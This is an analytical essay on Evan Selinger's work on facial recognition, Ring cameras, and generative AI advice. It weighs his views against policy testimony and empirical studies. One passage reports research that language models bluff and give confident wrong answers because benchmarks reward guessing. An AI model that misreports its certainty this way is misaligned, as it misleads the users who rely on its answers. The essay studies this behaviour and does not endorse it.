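In Wired's *Some US Cities Are Moving Into Real-Time Facial Surveillance* (2019), Selinger also says that the debate about bias overlooks abuse by the people who operate the systems. The 2020 paper describes a careless search in which police who had no usable photo of a suspect used a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson, because witnesses' descriptions resembled him.

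According to the news page of his university, RIT, Selinger also spoke to Consumer Reports in May 2019, after it found that some Facebook users lacked the setting for turning face recognition off. The case illustrates the weakness of consent in its simplest form, since these users had no way to refuse. RIT also lists interviews with Vox in January 2020, about the Facebook settlement, and with Consumer Reports in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition business.

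In a New York Times essay of October 2019, Selinger and Hartzog supported a "wide-ranging ban" but said that limits on police body cameras, driver's licence databases, public housing and schools would be an important start. They were evidently willing to accept partial measures on the way to a ban, despite their warnings about partial permission.

The headline of that essay was a question about what happens when employers can read their workers' facial expressions. Selinger returned to the workplace on *Hardly Working*, Brent Orrell's podcast for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. LanguaTalk's *Hardly Working with Brent Orrell* dates the 45-minute episode, on surveillance and obscurity "in Work and Society", to 11 May 2023. An employer, unlike someone watching a crowd, already knows who the people are, so the threat is to the other half of the definition of obscurity,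 that information is hard to *understand*. A manager may soon forget a bored face in a meeting, but software that scores every face produces a record that someone can search and compare, and the scores may be wrong about what the faces mean.

### Ring and the slippery slope

Amazon's Ring sells doorbell cameras and runs an app, Neighbors, where people share footage and warnings. In October 2021 Selinger gave two interviews about how products like this spread surveillance. The online magazine OneZero published the first on 20 October. According to RIT, it was about how to recognise when technology is leading people down a slippery slope. Selinger had defended the same kind of argument in The Boston Globe that September. The second interview was a 24 October episode of the podcast *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2021). Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, had invited Selinger to discuss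 his article with Darrin Durant in the journal *Science as Culture*, which was about Ring as a slippery slope. The other guest was Chris Gilliard, who had also written critically about Ring.

The book's requirement of a plausible mechanism for each step is easier to meet with Ring than with the face-unlocked phone. Once a camera is on the door, the company can add sharing, alerts or a new way for the police to request footage without the owner buying or installing anything. It also has a commercial reason to keep adding features. This slope depends on incentives and installed hardware, which an outsider can document, so it relies less on claims about habit.

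*In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism* (Hendrix, 2026) is a March 2026 interview with Selinger and Albert Fox Cahn, who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group in New York. Selinger said Ring was never going to be "just a camera", because a company that wants to seem disruptive has to offer add-ons.

Cahn said that Ring had sold people a myth of safety for years and never had the data to show that its cameras reduced crime. He recommended window bars, better locks and lights on timers, whose benefits and costs are easy to understand. Selinger agreed that the safety benefit was unproven and added that there was "a lot of evidence" of the opposite effect, with people becoming very anxious. He said Ring had combined a camera network with the dynamics of social media, where people are quick to anger, and then told customers that good neighbours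 report their suspicions. Cahn said he had argued with relatives about an app that bombarded them with alarming notifications.

Neither man gave a figure or named a study. Cahn's point is about the burden of proof. Ring could answer it by comparing burglaries on streets that gained many cameras with those on similar streets that did not, provided the study also checked whether burglars had moved to nearby streets. Cahn called his own alternatives "evidence-based" but gave no numbers for them either.

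Selinger's claim is stronger and would be harder to establish. Nervous people are probably more likely to buy a security camera, so a survey showing that Ring owners are more fearful than their neighbours would not prove that the product had frightened them. A better test would be to give cameras to randomly chosen households, switch the alerts off for half of them, and ask everyone about their fears some months later. His explanation is plausible, but listeners cannot judge the size of the effect from the interview.

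Cahn extended the criticism to Flock, a company that sells camera systems to homeowners' associations and police departments. He said that cameras sold to prevent crime were being misused for immigration enforcement and abortion prosecutions. Hendrix had raised the subject by mentioning a recent Super Bowl advertisement about a lost dog, which he attributed to Flock but which was for Ring's Search Party feature. According to the Avery Review, viewers called the advertisement creepy and dystopian, some publicly switched off their doorbells, and Ring's rival Wyze mocked it with an advertisement called "Definitely Only for Dogs".

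The outcry supports Selinger's view that Ring would become more than a doorbell. It fits less well with his view that people stop noticing, since the public still objected to a search across a whole neighbourhood after years of living with these cameras.

### Could the police keep it under strict rules?

Many people who accept most of this criticism still oppose a ban. Rob Atkinson, in ITIF's *Should We Ban Facial Recognition?* (2019), said the issue was the rules for using the technology, not the technology itself. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, worked out what such rules might be. In *Written Testimony of Barry Friedman* (2021), he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he had "wrestled with" the idea of a ban and decided that regulation could secure the benefits while removing most of the harm.

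Friedman treats three uses separately:

| Use | What the system does | Friedman's position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares two images to confirm an identity, as at a border | Less worrying, with proper controls |
| Identification | Searches a database for the person in a still image | Allow under strict regulation |
| Surveillance | Tracks people across live or stored video | Do not allow; reconsider only once regulation of identification has proved itself |

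An elected body would have to approve the system before the police could use it to identify people. The police could use it only for serious crimes such as murder, rape and child kidnapping, and only after persuading a judge that the photo showed a real suspect. Trained officers not involved in the investigation would review the matches, and defendants would learn that the police had used the system. Friedman also wanted realistic tests. One police agency searched a database 69 times as large as the largest one the government's standards institute used for testing.

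Friedman thought facial recognition could have real benefits. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 69 per cent of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has overturned, and a well-designed system might make identification more objective. But he admitted that the evidence for benefits was anecdotal and that nobody knew how many cases the technology had solved. He said the police should not use it until rules were in place, except perhaps in controlled experiments. Friedman and Selinger therefore both wanted the police to stop using it in 2021, but disagreed about whether the police should ever resume.

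They also differ over whose faces the police should search. Friedman would not confine searches to mugshots, because decades of discriminatory arrests have filled those databases with Black and Latino faces. He thinks including everyone would be fairer. Selinger and Hartzog see the danger in having a searchable record of everyone's face at all, even a fairly compiled one.

Selinger and Hartzog argue that rules like those Friedman proposes will not hold. In their view, if the police may search faces in an emergency, people get used to the exception and officials ask for another, until little of the rule is left. An essay posted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society similarly argues that procedural requirements are "no match" for the infrastructure and the incentives to exploit it.

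Friedman's best counterexample is DNA, another invasive biometric that Congress has allowed the police to use under legal controls. The comparison is imperfect, because police cannot collect DNA from a crowd with a camera. Wiretapping is a closer comparison. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Verge that wiretap rules work partly because the phone company holds the equipment and may be liable if it helps the police without a court order. When a police department runs its own face searches, there is no outside company that can refuse. This is a good reason to doubt that a warrant requirement would be enough by itself, but it could also be a reason to have someone other than the police hold the database. Selinger and Hartzog make a much more general prediction, that every exception will grow, and support it mainly with the history of other surveillance tools.

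### Bans and limits in late 2026

Congress did not pass the 2020 moratorium bill, and rules on facial recognition in the United States still vary by city and state. By August 2020, thirteen cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned government use. Massachusetts, Maine and Washington State had passed laws on police or government use by the time Friedman testified. In Detroit, the settlement of Robert Williams's case bars the police from arresting anyone on a facial recognition result alone. That rule addresses mistaken matches but does little to limit accurate searches, which Selinger and Hartzog fear most.

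The European Union has gone further. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as preventing terrorism and finding missing people. Friedman also opposed this kind of surveillance. Selinger and Hartzog would object to the exceptions, but the prohibition is less than two years old, so it is too early to know whether they will widen as the two predict.

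## Generative AI and the case for gradual change

According to RIT, The Washington Post published an interview with Selinger on 3 June 2025 about how to use generative AI and when to trust it. By then he had been writing about chatbots for two years, including in a Boston Globe essay headlined "We don't want chatbots to come off as people".

In *We trust AI chatbots too much. Here's how to fight it*, the Post reporter Shira Ovide (2025) blames this trust on "automation bias", people's tendency to believe a machine even when it contradicts what they already know. Faulty location data once led people to confront the innocent occupants of a Kansas farm, and some lawyers have risked fines by submitting unchecked AI output to courts. AI companies warn users about mistakes, but the products seem authoritative and many people ignore the warnings. In the article, the software developer Simon Willison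 advises people to "distrust but verify".

That advice suits people who can verify a model's output. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes people who can't, such as a student who doesn't recognise an invented citation and a business owner who can't follow the formulas a model has put in a spreadsheet. The essay also argues that a system that is usually correct trains its users to trust it too much. Selinger made a similar point in 2018 about the "I agree" button, which he thought trained people to click. Bailey's *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* (2025) adds that many readers take fluency as a sign of truth, especially when the answer appears inside a search engine or email program they already trust.

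### A chatbot that never advises

By January 2026 Selinger wanted to change chatbots as well as their users' habits. He wrote in The Boston Globe that people should use AI to brainstorm but not take its advice. On 1 March Hendrix interviewed him and Cahn about their new book for the Tech Policy Press podcast. Selinger said in the interview that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should not give "any advice at all".

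Selinger said people first used chatbots much like "a fancy browser", to find information, but in the past year or two had turned to them for legal, medical and personal advice. He called the companies disingenuous because they tell users in their terms of service to consult a professional as well, while in their publicity they promise knowledge to people who cannot afford a lawyer or would wait months for a doctor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said on late-night television that he asked ChatGPT for advice on raising his child.

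Selinger set aside the environmental harm of chatbots and the disputes over intellectual property to concentrate on usefulness. He would have preferred a simpler tool that retrieves information, suggests possibilities and helps people reach their own decisions, without ever making recommendations. His reason was that the models lack metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge, so "they don't know what they don't know".

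Selinger used himself as the example. If he told a chatbot he was thinking of going on the job market and asked what he could do, it would make some assumptions and list his options. A good friend would probably first ask whether somebody with a stable, tenured job really wants to look for another one now, but the chatbot would not.

The example is a problem for Selinger's own proposal. The chatbot in it is only brainstorming, which he would still allow, but it takes the question as given and its list omits the option of staying put. Forbidding the words "I recommend" would not restore that option. Brainstorming is also hard to separate from recommending in practice, since a chatbot that lists five treatments has already chosen which five to mention and which to put first. His proposal may still help if people are more suspicious of a list than of a recommendation, but he offered no evidence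 that they are.

### What tests of AI advice have found

Researchers study part of what Selinger calls metacognition as "calibration". A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models of the time and found the larger ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also predict which questions they could answer, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task.

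*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models bluff partly because the usual tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. OpenAI's published comparison of two of its models on short factual questions shows how much bluffing can fall. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, with almost the same share of correct answers.

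The claim that chatbots don't know what they don't know is therefore too broad. Some can judge the limits of their knowledge fairly well, and training can improve this. But these tests concern facts, while the chatbot in Selinger's example lacks information about him, which it could get by asking. Whether it would ask is easy to test, but the answer may differ between models, and Selinger did not name one.

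The best evidence for his worry comes from medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the group without a model.

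This supports Selinger's view that a model's expertise does not automatically reach the person asking. It gives less support to his remedy. Participants often left out details the model needed, and often missed the right suggestion when it made one. A brainstorming tool would still require people to choose from a list. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is better evidence of how people use chatbots than of the quality of the advice available now.

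Advice can work better when the person receiving it can judge it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a GPT-4o system that reviewed their decisions and alerted them to possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI helped run the study. Selinger's rule would forbid the system's advice, but the system was also a modest addition to a working clinic, the kind of change he and Cahn usually recommend.

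Refusing good advice also has a downside. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance and underreliance as opposite failures, and notes that people sometimes ignore accurate recommendations after seeing a machine make mistakes. A ban on advice deals only with overreliance, and would mainly hurt the people Selinger himself mentioned, who cannot get an appointment. A narrower rule, such as requiring a chatbot to ask about a user's circumstances before it recommends anything important, would fit the evidence better.

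### The pressure to be "AI first"

Selinger told Hendrix about a talk he had given the previous semester at a business ethics conference. He warned an audience of small business owners that careless automation could make their firms less efficient, that somebody would have to fix shoddy AI output, or "slop", and that workers resent fixing it. He thought the talk was going well, but the audience looked forlorn. He concluded that many of the owners had already made the mistakes he was describing.

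He thought they had acted on a message everyone now hears, that only "AI first" companies will succeed and that managers want "AI first" employees. His students hear it while facing a poor market for entry-level jobs. They also hear that AI will not cause mass unemployment as long as they learn critical thinking and basic knowledge along with AI skills. Selinger said that learning AI skills and learning the rest do not fit together like the halves of an Oreo cookie. A student who expects constant disruption has good reason to think short-term, get the highest grades possible and ask for a five-point summary instead of reading the book.

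Selinger said these students were afraid and felt unable to study for the long term. He did not accuse them of cheating or laziness. His account resembles the argument he and Frischmann made about online contracts in 2018, since each student makes a sensible choice and the result is an education nobody wanted. But people click "I agree" out of habit, whereas these students have thought about their position. Adding friction to slow them down would not help much if employers kept rewarding the same behaviour.

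Selinger also said that some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as hiring too many people during the pandemic. He cited investigative reporting for this but didn't name any specific reports. If he is right, students are reacting partly to layoffs that AI didn't cause.

Cahn was more confident that the pressure would pass. He thought the fear of missing out on AI was starting to fade as people saw how far the products fell short, although he sensed something close to despair among his own students. Selinger had seen signs of fatigue on a small scale. Some students post chatbot-written comments on class discussion boards and get chatbot-written replies, which has left other students wanting somebody to understand them. Their papers show thought, and they thank him for reading them. He spends more time on those papers, but said he could not do so for everyone.

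### Upgrades, lottery tickets and warning signs

Selinger offered the no-advice chatbot as an example of the "upgrader's mindset" from *Move Slow and Upgrade* (Cambridge University Press, February 2026). Selinger and Cahn use "upgrade" for a gradual improvement whose costs and benefits people can reasonably predict, such as making water cleaner through decades of environmental rules. They contrast it with disruptive innovation, which they compare to cleaning up a lake by adding an invasive species. They also compare an innovator to someone who spends a dollar on a lottery ticket instead of putting it in the bank, as an upgrader would.

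Although Hendrix wrote the book's foreword, he pressed its authors on the obvious objection that a listener might take it for an argument against innovation and reform. Populists on the left and right, he noted, think the status quo is broken and see technology as a way to shake it up. Cahn called this a "false binary" because people do not have to choose between a broken status quo and an "unhinged lottery ticket scheme". He argued that most progress on important problems has come from small improvements too boring to get attention.

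Selinger added that the book was "not a screed against disruptive moonshots". He said people had "tremendously overvalued" such projects and had come to treat anyone who pointed out the risks as out of touch. The book likewise says that society needs both disruptive and gradual change.

That position is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about proportions, which the lottery comparison does not settle. Selinger and Cahn say that upgraders plan for the median case and innovators for the best case. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten projects. Nine fail completely and one returns $30 million. The median project returns nothing, but the investor has tripled the money. Planning for the median would rule out the whole portfolio. A real lottery is a bad investment because its average return is below the price of a ticket, and Selinger and Cahn would have to show that the same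 is true of disruptive technology.

Their better argument, in the same chapter, is that investors keep the profits while the public bears much of the damage, so a profitable project can still leave society worse off. This would justify caution even about bets with a good average return.

It is also hard to say in advance which projects are upgrades. Cahn's main success story on the podcast was the mRNA vaccine. Scientists had improved the technology for decades, and governments then spent heavily to get vaccines to market quickly during the pandemic, which he admitted was "a bit of a moonshot". The book calls their rapid development a remarkable breakthrough. Cahn sets the vaccines apart because there was evidence for them when people invested. That distinction is more useful than the one between fast and slow, since the last stage was very fast.

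When Hendrix asked for a checklist, Selinger gave him a set of warning signs:

| Warning sign | Selinger's example |
|---|---|
| A solution in search of a problem | The metaverse, which nobody could clearly define |
| Fear of missing out | Firms that rushed into big data and now feel they must be "AI first" |
| Hope of outsized returns without the risk | Joining each new trend with no evidence of where it leads |
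| No consultation with the people it should benefit | Ring, which he doubted had asked many people whether it would improve their neighbourhoods |
| Values that people dismiss as outdated | AI avatars that interview job applicants |

These are sensible questions for a manager to ask a salesman. They are less reliable for predicting failure, because Selinger and Cahn drew them from past cases, most of them failures. Early home computers also had no clear purpose for most families, and a fair test would apply the list to successful products as they looked at launch.

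The last warning sign concerns job interviews conducted by avatars. Selinger's students tell him that employers ignore applicants so often that even a rejection email has become a "badge of honor". When applicants are already ignored this often, he said, using an avatar to interview them shows that the company does not care enough to talk to them. He thought this inherently dehumanising, whether or not the software picks good employees, and said some such uses should be "off the table".

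Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested something close to this with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed others, and people made the hiring decisions for both groups. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, and applicants rated both kinds of interview about equally. When the researchers let applicants choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. Selinger could answer that people can accept treatment that demeans them, and that a voice is not an avatar. But his objection concerns the message applicants receive, and most applicants in this study do not seem to have taken that message from the AI interviews.

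### Is AI another metaverse?

Both guests compared AI with the metaverse, the virtual world on which Meta has spent billions. Selinger said that when he asks people what they want AI to make more efficient, and how, they often have no plan but are sure they will "get there". Cahn spoke of a bubble "constantly on the brink of bursting". He said product managers at large technology companies had told him that they could not find profitable uses for their models, and that where a model could replace manual work, running it cost more than paying people the minimum wage.

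Selinger and Cahn also discussed the book on 6 April with Mark Hurst, host of the radio show *Techtonic* (RSS Parrot, *Techtonic with Mark Hurst on WFMU*). In his newsletter article about the book, *In praise of moving slow* (Creative Good), Hurst groups AI with cryptocurrency and suspects that AI is the largest bubble anyone has seen. Cahn spoke with Ovide, without Selinger, at the NYU Engelberg Center's *Book Event*.

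The comparison with the metaverse is now weaker in one respect. By the book's account, the metaverse failed because few consumers wanted it, and people plainly want AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by July 2025. When Anthropic announced a funding round that September, it reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. Cahn's product managers may have described their own products accurately, but the industry has found paying customers. AI could still be a bubble, since investors can overpay for a useful technology.

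It is less clear whether the customers get their money's worth. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks and found that the 16 developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In McKinsey's survey *The State of AI in 2025*, 39 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit.

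The programming experiment shows that AI can slow down even skilled people, much as Selinger warned the business owners. But the customer-support agents benefited, and the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. The evidence supports his complaint about vague plans more strongly. A company that simply asked those developers how AI was affecting their work would have concluded that it was helping when it was slowing them down. A company could make a similar mistake by counting how much code its programmers write without checking whether customers get more software they use.

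The podcast does not discuss an AI takeover or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Publicity for *Re-Engineering Humanity* had mentioned an AI rebellion, but only to set it aside. The omission is natural if AI is one more fad, because a product that barely works is unlikely to seize power. The chapter on generative AI in Selinger and Cahn's book also describes the systems as pattern-matchers that only simulate intelligence and are nowhere near human-level generality. Selinger and Cahn were writing around the start of 2025, so their description is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. More capable AI would weaken the comparison with the metaverse but strengthen the argument for moving slowly, because mistakes with a powerful and widely used system do more damage than mistakes with one that few people want.
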